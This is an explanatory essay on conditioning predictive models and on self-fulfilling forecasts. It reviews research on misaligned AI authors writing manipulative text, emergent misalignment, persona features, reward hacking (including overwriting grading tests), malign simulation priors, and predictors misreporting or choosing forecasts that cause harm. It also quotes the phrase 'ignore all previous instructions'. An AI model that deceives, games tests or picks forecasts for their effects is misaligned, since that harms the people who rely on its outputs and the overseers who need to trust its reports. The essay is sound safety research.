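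They found a hint of this in an old model. Given the heading "The future of AI", text-davinci-002 wrote a bland article about automation and jobs, then added a line attributing it to an AI writer. When they asked for the author's name right after the heading, before any article text, the model gave the name Sophia. The bland text may have made the model more likely to predict an AI author. But its fine-tuning may also have made it more likely to mention AI, and a line about the author at the end of an article may be more common in AI-written text.

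The serious danger is a misaligned AI that writes to manipulate its readers. A model can imitate such an AI without having trained on text by one, because it can infer from human writing that one might exist and what it might try to do. The imitation would be imperfect but could still do harm. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow even though the researcher is only human.

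### How likely is an AI author?

Suppose a user asks for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, published within a year. As an invented example, the model gives a weight of 10⁻⁵ to human researchers writing such a document and 5 × 10⁻⁵ to a misaligned AI writing a convincing fake. The probability that the author is the AI is then

5 × 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 83%

If the user asks for a solid but ordinary paper, the weight for human authors might be 0.1. With the same weight for the AI, the probability of an AI author falls to about 0.05%. The table adds some cases in between.

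| Weight for human authors | Probability of a misaligned AI author | Independent samples for one expected bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary paper) | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 0.001 | 4.8% | 21 |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.00001 (full solution) | 83% | 1.2 |

The AI's weight is the same in every row because a superintelligence could presumably fake any of these documents. This assumption is cautious, since an AI might have no reason to fake an ordinary paper. But the table leaves out weaker AI systems, such as chatbots, which could easily have written such a paper.

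Hubinger and colleagues point out that conditioning would be safe only in a world that was already fairly safe. If misaligned AI is unlikely to exist, a good model will mostly predict human authors and its output will be fairly safe, but if misaligned AI is likely, the model will often predict that AI instead. To reduce the danger, a user has to get the model to predict a safer world than the real one.

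### Imagining a world with less AI

One way to do this is to write a prompt that implies AI development has stopped. Hubinger and colleagues suggest reports of a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories, a severe solar flare, or a long slump in AI research. They also consider a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work.

A future disaster cannot rule out a misaligned AI that already exists in secret. If that AI can fake anything the model might observe, it can fake the news of the disaster along with the research. So if a prompt is less probable than the existence of such an AI, the model will mostly produce text that the AI would write.

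In the first example, suppose that 10⁻⁵ of the AI's weight belongs to a hidden AI that already exists and the other 4 × 10⁻⁵ to AIs that someone might build during the year. The user adds a disaster that has a 1 in 100 chance and would stop anyone from building the later AIs. The weight for human authors drops to 10⁻⁷, because the disaster and the human breakthrough now both have to happen. The hidden AI's weight stays at 10⁻⁵, so the probability that it is the author rises to 99%.

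The same disaster helps much more when the document comes from the distant future. Suppose that over 20 years, the weight on humans solving the problem is 0.2 and the weight on misaligned AIs faking a solution is 0.3. Nearly all of that 0.3 comes from AIs that nobody has built yet.

| Document requested | AI author, no disaster | AI author, with disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution within a year | 83% | 99% |
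| Full solution within 20 years | 60% | 0.5% |

Adding the disaster to the prompt is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of an AI author by a larger proportion than that of a human author. The probabilities that matter are the model's, so if the model assigns nuclear war a much lower probability than the user does, a prompt about one could fall below the floor without the user noticing. Hubinger and colleagues think users could check the model's probabilities for future events, but they expect this to be much harder for alternative versions of the present. They also warn that the floor could be high by the time such capable models exist, because people would be unsure what other AI laboratories had built.

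### Other ways to avoid a misaligned author

Training only on older text would lower the minimum probability that the model assigns to an AI author. Talkie, the model trained on English from before 1931, would have almost no basis for predicting an AI author, but it also has very little information about computers. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might also use its own existence as evidence, and so predict only versions of the past that lead to someone building it.

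For work beyond any human's ability, the author almost has to be an AI, and the user can try to make it an aligned one. The prompt might say that every major laboratory has adopted a promising safety method, with more testing and cooperation than in the real world. But the user has to know which method to name, which raises the question of why nobody uses it to build the aligned AI directly. The prompt could instead describe the method vaguely and report that it works, which would help if the model is uncertain about the method. If the model gives the method almost no chance of working, however, it would treat the report as evidence of a mistake or deception. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see this approach mainly as a backup in case an attempt to exclude AI authors fails.

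A user could more modestly ask the model how to condition it safely. Progress on that question is more likely to come from humans than a full solution to alignment is, so the author is more likely to be human. The user must still make this first request safely, and the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists.

Users could also accept an untrustworthy author and ask only for proofs that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because few of the things people want from a powerful AI can be written as formal proofs, and a text that passes the check could still manipulate its reader.

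Another approach is to split a large research problem into many short projects and run a separate prompt for each. A project lasting a few months leaves less time for anyone to build a misaligned AI. If each run has a 0.05% chance of a bad author and the runs are independent, 2,000 runs produce one bad sample on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one. If instead the model has enough information to tell whether such an AI exists and only the user is unsure, either all the runs have a bad author or none do, and the chance of any bad sample stays at 0.05%.

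If runs are independent, a user could run each project three times and accept only an answer that at least two runs give. The chance that at least two of the three have a bad author is below one in a million. But voting does not help if all the runs have the same bad author, and a single bad output could do harm before the vote. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a predicted AI might try to hack the computers running the model.

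The runs must also stay separate. Suppose a user puts four ordinary papers from earlier runs into a new prompt as if they had just appeared. If each had an independent weight of 0.1, the four together have a weight of only 10⁻⁴, which raises the probability of an AI author to 33%. This rules out most plans to build a long research project by feeding each answer into the next prompt.

### Training a model to infer a bad character

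All of this assumes that a model infers what kind of author would write a text and then continues it as that author would. Some of the best evidence for this is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing insecure code. The models began to give toxic or otherwise harmful replies to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational.

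In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and trained matching models on good answers for comparison. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another language model graded the answers. After harmful training, 17% to 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and subject. The highest rate after training on good answers was 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

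*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an explanation that closely resembles the author calculation. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about that character. Suppose the odds of a malicious Assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious Assistant is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to write insecure code without being asked. Three examples of unrequested insecure code would make the odds even. If the user asks for insecure code, both kinds of Assistant would write it, so the example would not change the odds.

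This fits the absence of an effect with educational code. It also fits a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the prompts to request it, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. The account predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. Under the invented odds, 5,400 harmful examples would make a malicious Assistant practically certain, yet at least 65% of the answers in Vetter and colleagues' tests did not count as misaligned. A malicious character may behave well most of the time, and a careless one could also give subtly harmful advice.

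Researchers have also found signs of such characters inside the networks. They use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly contained quotes from morally questionable characters.

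Vetter and colleagues tested about 30 candidate features in each of their models, and about a fifth of them caused misalignment when strengthened. One feature in Gemma 3 27B normally activates on attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant. Strengthening it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning had. Strengthening random features had almost no effect in the three models where they tried it. Weakening a harmful feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model reduced its rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

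They then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most strongly, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Either the question-and-answer format or the AI's phrasing could explain the difference. If the phrasing does, that is another reason to keep AI-written text out of a corpus.

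Marks and colleagues give a simple example of a prompt producing a stock AI villain. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips. This goal is common in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think Anthropic's later training is very unlikely to have encouraged it. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and whether the network could have goals outside that character.

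### Training on text about AI

If a model infers that the author is an AI, its training text affects what kind of AI it predicts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

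The researchers told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In a typical scenario, the model chooses whether to make a successor AI loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The artificial documents described situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions.

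| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit extended to the textbook questions, while the effect of the bad examples did not. After the same further training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with added good examples made misaligned choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train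 away.

These results are encouraging for the plan to condition on aligned AI, because developers could make aligned AI characters more likely before a user writes any prompt. But the models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two options is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers also told the models that they were AIs, so the test did not measure when a model infers an AI author. A deceptive AI would probably also choose the aligned option in such a test. In a separate experiment, the added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

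Thousands of invented documents about well-behaved AI could also make the model too optimistic about how real AI systems behave, and therefore worse at predicting their risks.

Training text can also affect a model's behaviour without containing examples to imitate. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They generated two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set described a fictional Claude that often hacked its rewards, and the other described a Claude that never did.

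In their largest model, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the second set lowered it to 3.5%. The results were less consistent in smaller models. Further, more realistic training almost entirely removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, though smaller effects remained. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used an unusually large amount of artificial text.

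### Treating a deceptive text as evidence

The Scientist AI Predictor faces the same uncertainty about authors, but a deceptive author does not have to become the voice of its output. Suppose a paper claiming to solve alignment appears, with the weights from the first example. If the proposed method works in 90% of cases when humans wrote the paper and 10% when a misaligned AI did, the probability that it works is

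(1/6 × 90%) + (5/6 × 10%) ≈ 23%

A language model given the title of that paper would write the AI's version five times out of six. The Scientist AI Predictor would return 23%, which already accounts for the risk of deception.

LawZero applies the same reasoning to instructions hidden in text. The Predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a fact about what someone wrote, and it has no training to follow instructions in text. LawZero also cites Anthropic's finding that text about bad behaviour can make an AI more likely to behave badly, and argues that contextualization prevents this. Much of the protection probably comes from the kind of question the user asks. If someone asked the Predictor how often Claude would hack its rewards, written claims that Claude often does so should still raise the estimate.

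A misaligned author becomes dangerous again if it can manipulate the dataset. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has done this, but an AI that can fake an alignment solution might also be able to fake instrument readings, which would enter the dataset as facts and be treated as certain. Contextualization therefore protects much better against an AI that writes misleading papers than against one that controls the instruments.

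Even with untouched data, the posterior might favor the hypothesis that a hidden actor arranged the records to influence people. Accounting for such an actor makes the Predictor more accurate if the actor exists, but if not, the Predictor could give distorted answers while still being honest in LawZero's sense.

A user can also reintroduce the deceptive author by asking what it would say. The correct answer to "What would a misaligned AI write next?" is a forecast of dangerous text, and a program could repeat the question to produce a whole document. A public version that refused questions about agents' behaviour, as Fornasiere and colleagues propose, would block the obvious requests. A question about which of several letters would be most persuasive would be harder to recognise, because it need not mention an agent.

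In return, users can ask about the floor directly by writing "a misaligned AI already exists and faked this paper" in factual syntax and asking the model how probable it is.

### Malign priors and simulated data

Both routes face a stranger version of the hidden-author problem, in which the training data comes from a simulation. The argument is easiest to follow for Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length.

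Some short programs might describe whole universes that contain intelligent beings. If those beings wanted to influence a predictor, they could run a simulation that reproduced all its data so far and then changed at a moment that suited them. The past data could not count against this simulation, so the predictor would compare it with the ordinary explanation by program length. An explanation whose program was 10 bits shorter would be about 1,000 times as likely as the other. Researchers call this the malign prior argument because the danger comes from the weights the predictor gives to explanations before it sees any data.

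Nobody has measured the length of either explanation. The program for the simulation has to describe a universe, its inhabitants and their choice of data to copy, which might easily take more information than the ordinary explanation. But a large universe with many simulators can follow from simple laws, so the program could also be short.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term *anthropic capture* for cases where a predictor treats its data as the product of a simulation. This could happen under any prompt if the predictor gives a high probability to a future AI running many simulations of it. An unlikely prompt can also cause it, because a convenient coincidence is less surprising in a simulation that someone controls. If a model gives the simulation a probability of 10⁻³, a document that had a 10⁻³ probability of coming from humans is equally likely to have come from the simulators. Using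 older training data would not lower the simulation's probability, since someone could simulate the past as well.

A language model's best protection is to work like the fixed camera described earlier and predict only certain physical sources. A network might never represent the simulation, because doing so would not help it predict its training data. But a network that searches very broadly for explanations could include the simulation too. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a model that resists influence from simulators, much as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but they think such a model would have to be closer to an agent. They conclude that developers would probably need to inspect the network's internals to be confident that the problem was solved.

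Scientist AI may in principle be more exposed to this problem, because it aims for a full Bayesian posterior over explanations of its data and so resembles a general inductor more than a predictor with a fixed camera. If the posterior P_n gave too much weight to simulators, better training would bring the Predictor closer to the wrong answer. Neither the safety bound nor an accurate guardrail would reveal the error, because both rely on P_n.

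LawZero could choose a prior that gives such explanations very little weight. Its prior covers statements about the world, so it does not have to include every possible program. Users could also ask the Predictor how likely it is that the data comes from a simulation. A high probability would be a clear warning, but a low one would be reassuring only if it reflected the assumptions behind the Predictor's other forecasts.

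## Handling forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about a bank, an election or an epidemic can change the outcome once people read it. To use such a forecast, people need to know what the predictor assumed about the forecast's influence. A related problem arises with a language model before anyone reads its output, because the model may have written part of the text it is continuing.

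### When a model continues its own text

After a few pages of a long document, a language model is mostly continuing its own output. If the model infers this, it has to predict what it will write next. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any prediction is then correct, because the model writes whatever it predicts.

Suppose a draft report has reached the words "The treatment is", and a human author would write "effective" next 70% of the time. If the model gives a probability of w to having written the draft itself, its probability p for "effective" should satisfy

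p = w × p + (1 − w) × 70%

For any w below 100%, the only solution is 70%. At 100%, the equation becomes p = p, and every value is a solution. In practice, a similar problem could appear at values of w just below 100%, because a network may have to guess its own p and put the guess into the right-hand side. With w at 99%, a guess of 20% gives 20.5%, so a model that puts a very high probability on its own authorship would return roughly whatever it guessed.

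This can happen only if the model can tell its own writing from a person's. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can hide who wrote a text from a capable model, for the same reason they doubt that users can disguise a prompt as a real document. They would prefer a model that continues any text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it.

The Scientist AI Predictor returns a single probability, so it has no long text of its own to continue. A user could still ask whether its answer to the question being asked will be above 50%. The formal language in Bengio and colleagues' paper excludes such questions by adding statements about published forecasts in layers. Each layer can mention only forecasts on questions from earlier layers, so no question can refer to its own answer. The answer can still affect the event the question is about.

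### A bank that fails because of a forecast

Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the figure is below 50%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, which then has a 20% chance of failing. If the figure is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 98% chance of failing.

A fixed point is a forecast that is correct given that it has been published. This bank has two, 20% and 98%. The table compares them with two other forecasts. The last column gives the expected squared error, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

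| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 98% | 0.16 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.02 |

A system that picked the forecast with the lowest error would publish 98%, and the bank would almost certainly fail. The system would choose that forecast because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict than an uncertain survival, not out of any ill will towards the bank. The logarithmic loss used to train language models gives the same ranking, with a loss of 0.10 for the 98% forecast and 0.50 for the 20% forecast. LawZero compares this to a World Cup footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make sure of it.

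Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same preference on a larger scale. A predictor that chose its forecasts for accuracy would favour a world that is easy to predict, and dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan with a catastrophic forecast, so the predictor would do best by choosing forecasts that look good to readers, who are poor judges of complicated, distant futures. Some forecasts could also come true despite looking bad. For example, a forecast of a bank run could lead each depositor to withdraw because they expect the others to, even though they would all prefer the bank to survive.

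### What training on past text leaves open

A language model's forecasts cannot change the fixed corpus it trains on, so training never rewards a forecast for its effects. But training includes no case in which the model's forecast should have changed the outcome but didn't. A model that accounts for its influence can reach the same loss as one that ignores it, so the difference appears only after people use the model.

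The corpus does contain text by people who discuss how forecasts affect markets and elections, so a model can learn this kind of reasoning and might apply it to its own output. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Several ways of handling the question would then fit the training data equally well:

| How the model treats its own forecast | Forecast for the bank |
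|---|---|
| Ignores it | 30% |
| Guesses that readers will see 40%, then works out what follows | 20% |
| Guesses that readers will see 60%, then works out what follows | 98% |
| Searches for fixed points and picks the most accurate | 98% |

Hubinger and colleagues consider the search for fixed points the most dangerous of these approaches, because the model would select outputs for their effects on the world. Stopping after one step isn't necessarily dangerous, but it makes the answer depend on a starting guess that nobody chose.

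Consequence invariance, LawZero's rule that no training signal may depend on what a prediction brings about, prevents training from rewarding the system for causing the collapse, but it does not determine how the trained system handles the question. The mathematical version forbids favouring one fixed point over another only when a consequence shuffle can swap them. This requires the two fixed points to have the same prior probability, which a healthy bank and a collapsed one may not have.

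### What scoring rules reward

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for grading forecasts that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true beliefs. Squared error and logarithmic loss are examples. This guarantee assumes that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when it can, adapting the *performative prediction* framework of Perdomo and colleagues (2020). In that framework, a *performatively optimal* forecast has the best expected score once its influence on the outcome is counted. A *performatively stable* forecast has the best expected score when the outcome probabilities it produces are held fixed, which makes it a fixed point.

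For the bank above, the forecast with the best score is also a fixed point. This is unusual and happens only because depositors react all at once at a forecast of 50%. Suppose instead that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of failure by a set amount, and that 40% is the only fixed point. The table shows which forecast then has the lowest expected squared error.

| Rise in the chance of failure per point of forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Actual chance of failure after it |
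|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 points | 39% | 40% |
| 0.3 points | 32.5% | 38% |
| 0.4 points | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 points | 0% | 20% |

A forecast slightly below 40% loses very little accuracy, and it calms depositors, which makes the bank more likely to survive and its outcome easier to predict. At the bottom of the table, the best-scoring forecast is a 0% chance of failure, even though the bank's actual chance of failing is 20%.

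Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even when the fixed point is unique. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, excluding forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. In their simulations with a quadratic rule, errors of more than 5–10% were common. They give a bank-run example with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, but by their formula, a forecast of 100% scores better than either and leads to a run 95% of the time.

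For yes-or-no questions, a designer can reduce the error by changing the rule. Every proper rule comes from a convex function G(p), the expected score of a forecast p that is correct. The slope of G measures what the forecaster gains by moving the outcome, and its curvature measures the penalty for inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most

influence of the forecast × slope of G / curvature of G

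If G(p) is e^(−kp), for example, the slope divided by the curvature is 1/k in size. With an influence of 0.3, the best forecast is off by 3 percentage points when k is 10 and by 0.3 points when k is 100. But this G is larger when failure is less likely, so the rule would favour the 20% fixed point over the 98% one. That is the better outcome, but the rule would favour it only because the designer has given the forecaster a reason to prevent the bank from failing. Hubinger and colleagues object to this kind of fix because rewarding forecasts for producing good outcomes amounts to building an agent. For questions with more than two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

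*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation. It constructs a simple class of rules that does deter manipulation in a model with audits.

Another approach is to change how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures, including repeated retraining and prediction markets, lead to fixed points or close to them, because each update treats the latest outcomes as given. Suppose developers retrain a model on what happened to many banks like the one above. If the first version publishes 40%, about 20% of the banks fail, the next version publishes 20%, and the forecasts settle there. If the first version publishes 60%, they settle at 98%. Whether most of the banks fail therefore depends on the first forecast, even though no version's forecast is chosen to cause failures.

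### One forecast for each possible response

Sometimes no single number is a correct forecast, because the forecast affects the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. If a forecaster puts the probability of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, the government orders social distancing and there are few cases. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and there are many.

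The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing a separate forecast for each possible response, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster has only a diagram of what can cause what, a correct forecast is guaranteed only when the chosen condition cuts every link between the forecast and the outcome.

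For the bank, the equivalent is to publish two probabilities of failure, 20% if depositors stay and 98% if they leave. Both are correct, but a depositor can't learn from them what the other depositors will do, which is what the depositor most needs to know.

Conditional forecasts also create a new way for a predictor to improve its score by misreporting, because only the forecast for the chosen option gets tested. Suppose a regulator can guarantee a bank's deposits, which leaves a 30% chance that the bank fails, or do nothing, which leaves a 95% chance. The regulator picks the option with the lower forecast chance of failure. If the predictor reports both figures accurately, the regulator chooses the guarantee, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.21. If it instead reports a 96% chance of failure with the guarantee, the regulator does nothing. The false forecast is then never tested,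 and the accurate 95% forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.05.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more predictors compete, scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the others. If two predictors both give 95% for doing nothing, neither gains when the regulator does nothing, however easy the outcome is to predict. If a rival gives the correct 30% for the guarantee and the regulator acts on it, the predictor that claimed 96% has an expected error 0.44 higher than the rival's. The paper proves that this zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the choice, and that no other form of joint scoring does.

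The paper also tests the idea on models in a toy environment. Models trained to compete did not learn to influence outcomes, even where the environment rewarded it. When a model had already learned to influence outcomes, competitive training removed the behavior faster and more completely than taking away the reward did. A toy environment can show that the incentive works as the theorem predicts, but not that two large networks would behave the same way outside training. Competition also doesn't protect against a mistake that the predictors share, because neither loses to the other by making it.

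Boeken and colleagues suggest grading a forecast on its distance from the probability that it produces. Both of the bank's fixed points, 20% and 98%, would then have zero error, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer the collapse. But nobody can observe that probability directly. If two similar banks react independently to the same forecast f, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) equals the squared distance on average. This estimate isn't available for a one-off event, because there is no second outcome. The method also doesn't determine which of the two fixed points the forecaster chooses, so something else has to.

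### Hiding the forecast or asking about the past

Hubinger and colleagues look for prompts that prevent the model's forecast from affecting what it predicts. The obvious prompt describes a world where nobody reads the output of predictive models. But people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, such as a takeover by a misaligned AI.

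Hubinger and colleagues prefer to choose at random which forecasts go unread, an approach they relate to the *counterfactual oracle* that Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017. Before each forecast, people commit to drawing a random number and leaving the forecast unread if a certain number comes up. They then write in the prompt that this number came up. The unread forecast has no readers to influence, and the commitment provides an innocent reason why nobody read it.

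If the draw is too unlikely, it can itself be evidence of rigging. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to the existence of a hidden AI that would certainly rig the draw. If the number comes up by chance once in 1,000 draws, the prompt raises that probability to about 1%. If it comes up once in ten draws, the probability rises to only 0.01%, but people must then actually discard a tenth of their forecasts to keep their commitment.

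A forecast made this way can still do damage if someone publishes it. For the bank above, the model would answer 30%, the chance of failure when nobody sees a forecast. Publishing that figure would lower the chance to 20%, so the forecast would be wrong but harmless. For a weaker bank with a 60% chance of failing when nobody sees a forecast, publishing that figure would start a run. The method removes the model's incentive to cause a collapse, but people still have to work out what publishing a forecast will do.

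Users can also limit their questions to the past, which no forecast can change. They could ask whether the bank's loans were sound last month, and draw their own conclusions about its future. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking about the period between the end of the training data and the building of the model. Asking about earlier times gives the user more freedom, but the model then has to set aside its data about what really happened. In either case, the model must correctly infer that it did not exist at the time in question, because otherwise it might still try to account for its own influence.

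### Predictors that ignore their own influence

These forecasts would be simpler to handle if the predictor never considered its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues call this *consequence-blindness*, a term they take from Hudson and colleagues. It describes how the finished system reasons, and training on past text does not guarantee it. It differs from consequence invariance, which limits what developers may reward during training.

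The problem is also hard to define, because a forecast can affect its own accuracy in several ways. People may react to it. Another AI may predict the forecast and act before anyone publishes it. The forecast may change which questions people ask next, and how many. A model might also treat its own answer as evidence about what similar models will answer, even if the models never communicate.

A model that considered only what its answer causes would ignore this last connection but still account for depositors' reactions. Hubinger and colleagues mention a narrower kind of reasoning that would also ignore the answer's direct effects on other agents. They have no reliable way to train a model to reason in either way, and they are unsure whether such theories of decision-making apply to predictors.

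People react to published forecasts, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a predictor that ignores this influence will make systematic errors, but one that considers it may gain a reason to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Publishing a forecast as an intervention

Scientist AI tries to avoid the dilemma by separating the prediction from the decision to publish. During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the Predictor only hypothetical questions: whatever answer it may in fact give, how likely would the event be if the system were to output q? Bengio and colleagues, citing work by Ortega and colleagues from 2021, write the published forecast as an intervention:

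Q(the bank fails | do(the system publishes q))

Learning that a careful forecaster had published 98% would be evidence that the bank made bad loans last year. But intervening to make the system publish that number, written do(the system publishes 98%), can change only the probabilities of later events, such as withdrawals.

The scaffold, the ordinary code that calls the Predictor, can put this question for each possible forecast and compare the answers. For the first bank, it would get:

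| Forecast the system might publish | Predicted chance of failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 60% | 98% | 38 points |
| 98% | 98% | 0 |

Each row has one right answer given the data and the prior, so the Predictor never has to choose between fixed points. The scaffold chooses instead, and Bengio and colleagues require it to follow an explicit rule that people can audit.

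The choice of rule can decide whether the bank survives. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that doesn't depend on the forecast's consequences, such as picking the least certain forecast. Here that would be 20%, which is closer to even odds than 98%. But if another bank had fixed points at 1% and 60%, the same rule would pick 60%, and the bank would probably fail. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which gives the better result for both banks.

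A rule of this second kind chooses a forecast for its effects, so Hubinger and colleagues' objection applies to the system as a whole. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may then act like an agent, but they claim that people can read and change the scaffold's rule, which they could not do with a preference encoded in a network's weights. This is an advantage over a language model that settles on a fixed point internally, though it makes whoever writes the rule responsible for the outcome.

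When no fixed point exists, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold publish the forecast with the smallest gap, which could badly mislead people. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast is 50% or more, and a rescue cuts the chance of failure from 70% to 5%. Among whole percentages, 49% has the smallest gap, but if it is published, the actual chance of failure is 70%. It would be better to publish nothing, or to give separate forecasts with and without a rescue. If the regulator's response changed gradually with the forecast instead of jumping at 50%, a fixed point would always exist.

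### When the predicted reaction is wrong

All of this relies on the Predictor's answers about forecasts, most of which the system never publishes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making these answers accurate is an open problem. Historical data includes many reactions to economists' and newspapers' forecasts, but depositors may respond differently to an AI that they trust more. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. These could teach the Predictor how the do() format works, but would teach it much less about a real bank run.

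An error here can cause the harm that the method is meant to avoid, even if the Predictor is honest. Suppose depositors panic at a forecast of 15%, but the Predictor's answers are based on a threshold of 50%. The scaffold would publish 20% as the safe choice, and the bank would then have a 98% chance of failing, compared with 30% if the system had published nothing.

Consequence invariance allows developers to record the failure in the data for a later training run. If the record shows that the system published a forecast of 20% and a run followed, the next Predictor can learn that depositors are more nervous than expected. A language model trained on news reports of the same events might instead infer that the bank had been weak all along and that forecasts for similar banks should be higher. Publishing those forecasts would cause more failures, which would seem to confirm the inference.

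Finding a fixed point is harder when many forecasts affect one another. A single forecast, made in steps of one percentage point, has 101 possible values, which a program can easily check. Forecasts for ten banks that affect one another have about 10²⁰ possible combinations. The scaffold would be able to search only a small fraction of these, and the search method could influence which fixed point it finds.

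### Several predictors at once

Suppose two newspapers each publish their own Predictor's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail, and depositors start a run if either figure is 50% or more. If each Predictor predicts that the other newspaper will publish 98%, it will calculate a 98% chance of failure whatever its own newspaper publishes. Both newspapers then publish 98%, and both forecasts are accurate. If each Predictor had predicted that the other newspaper would publish 20%, both newspapers would have published 20%, and the bank would probably have survived. Neither scaffold can bring about the better result alone, even with a rule that minimises harm.

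If the two systems are copies of each other, it is also a mistake for either one to treat the other's forecast as fixed, because both will give the same answer. A system that took this into account could find the 20% solution. But it would then be treating its own answer as determining its copy's, and it could use the same reasoning to pick a forecast that comes true only because its copy publishes it too.

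Hubinger and colleagues think this connection undermines several of their remedies. Even if nobody reads a model's forecast, other AI systems may predict what it would have been and act on that. Asking about the past only partly helps if similar models already existed then. They conclude that users probably need to condition on a world with no powerful AI systems, which is stricter than excluding misaligned ones and harder to make plausible in a prompt.

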